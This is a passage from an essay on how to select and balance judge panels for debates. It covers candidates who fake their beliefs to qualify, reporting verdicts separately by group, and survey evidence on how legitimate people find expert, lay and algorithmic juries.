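| Lottery after rejecting the lowest fifth | 0.6 points | 54% |

Selecting within groups is clearly the best of these rules in theory. Its most visible drawback is that the cutoff for the right half would be about 0.4 standard deviations lower, so recruiters would reject some people on the left who had scored higher than people they accepted on the right. Balancing on several beliefs also divides the candidates into many small groups, since three issues with two sides each already produce eight.

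Recruiters also have to know what candidates believe, and people can lie about that too. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes a randomized survey in which 2,275 people reported whether they had recently had a flu shot. Some could take part regardless of their answer. Researchers told others they would qualify for a payment of $5, $10 or $20 only if they had been vaccinated or, in some groups, only if they had not. They found significant deception among people who weren't eligible.

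Faking is a bigger problem when one of the groups is rare, as Chandler and Paolacci (2017) point out in *Lie for a Dime*. If 50 of 1,000 candidates hold a rare belief and a tenth of the other 950 pretend to hold it, the recruiters will find 95 impostors and only 50 real believers. *MTurk character misrepresentation*, which studied workers on Amazon's online labour platform, found that impostors' later answers can be very different from those of real group members. A panel recorded as balanced could therefore be one-sided. The paper mainly advises removing the financial motive to lie, which recruiters could do by asking about beliefs in an earlier survey that doesn't mention judging.

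Researchers can also report each group's verdict separately. In the earlier balanced panel of ten, judges were right 80% or 60% of the time, depending on which party the truth suited. The two groups' majorities would agree on about 66% of questions, and about 97% of those shared verdicts would be right, compared with 91% of verdicts from a simple vote. However, a third of the questions would get no shared answer, and readers may simply believe their own side's judges.

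Community Notes, the system through which users of X add context to posts, generally shows a note to everyone only if people who have often disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. A debate panel could use the same rule for the verdicts that most need acceptance from both sides and leave the others open.

### Whether people would accept the verdicts

People who favour selection can argue that accurate judges serve everyone, since a panel that wrongly decides a drug is safe harms patients on the left and right alike. The opposing argument is that people won't accept a verdict from a panel chosen by a test on which their side scores lower. Romaniega Sancho also discusses the objection that excluding voters can express disrespect, regardless of its effect on accuracy, which is one reason to give every voter some weight.

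The best evidence here comes from Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. They asked 3,000 Americans to rate hypothetical juries that decide whether social media posts are harmfully misleading. Participants imagined that they disagreed with the jury's decision, since that is when legitimacy matters most. They rated each jury from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it should have the authority to decide. The table shows the average ratings for some of the juries.

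| Who decides | Average legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Three users of the platform, without a test or discussion | 3.15 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool, without a test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Three laypeople balanced by politics, without a test or discussion | 3.61 |
| Thirty laypeople from a nationally representative pool, with a test and discussion | 4.21 |
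| Thirty laypeople balanced by politics, with a test and discussion | 4.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |

Both Republicans and Democrats rated lay juries higher when jurors had to pass a test showing a minimum level of news knowledge and reasoning ability, so people don't reject selection itself. Increasing the jury from three members to 30 also raised ratings, but a further increase to 3,000 didn't.

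Other results partly support the opposing argument. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, although they valued the knowledge test for lay jurors. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans doubt who the experts are, and perhaps their political bias, more than what they know. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert juries, while Democrats did the reverse. The test also did not appear to make politically balanced juries more legitimate to Republicans. A panel that was 64% left, chosen with a questionnaire that secular psychologists wrote, could easily attract the same suspicion as the experts.

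Impartiality may not be enough to win acceptance. In a survey about Facebook's moderation, described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), participants considered algorithms the most impartial way to decide but thought expert panels more legitimate. So even if researchers proved that a skewed panel was fair, the side with fewer members might not accept it.

A trait score is likely to add little accuracy, and researchers lose little of that by balancing the panel, so there is no good reason to accept a political tilt for the sake of better verdicts. It is less clear whether the public would object to the test itself once the panel was balanced. Martel and colleagues didn't tell participants that one party scored lower on the test, and the juries' decisions were imaginary. In a more direct experiment, researchers would describe the same balanced panel to all participants, tell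 a random half which party passes the entry test less often, and then show everyone real verdicts they dislike.
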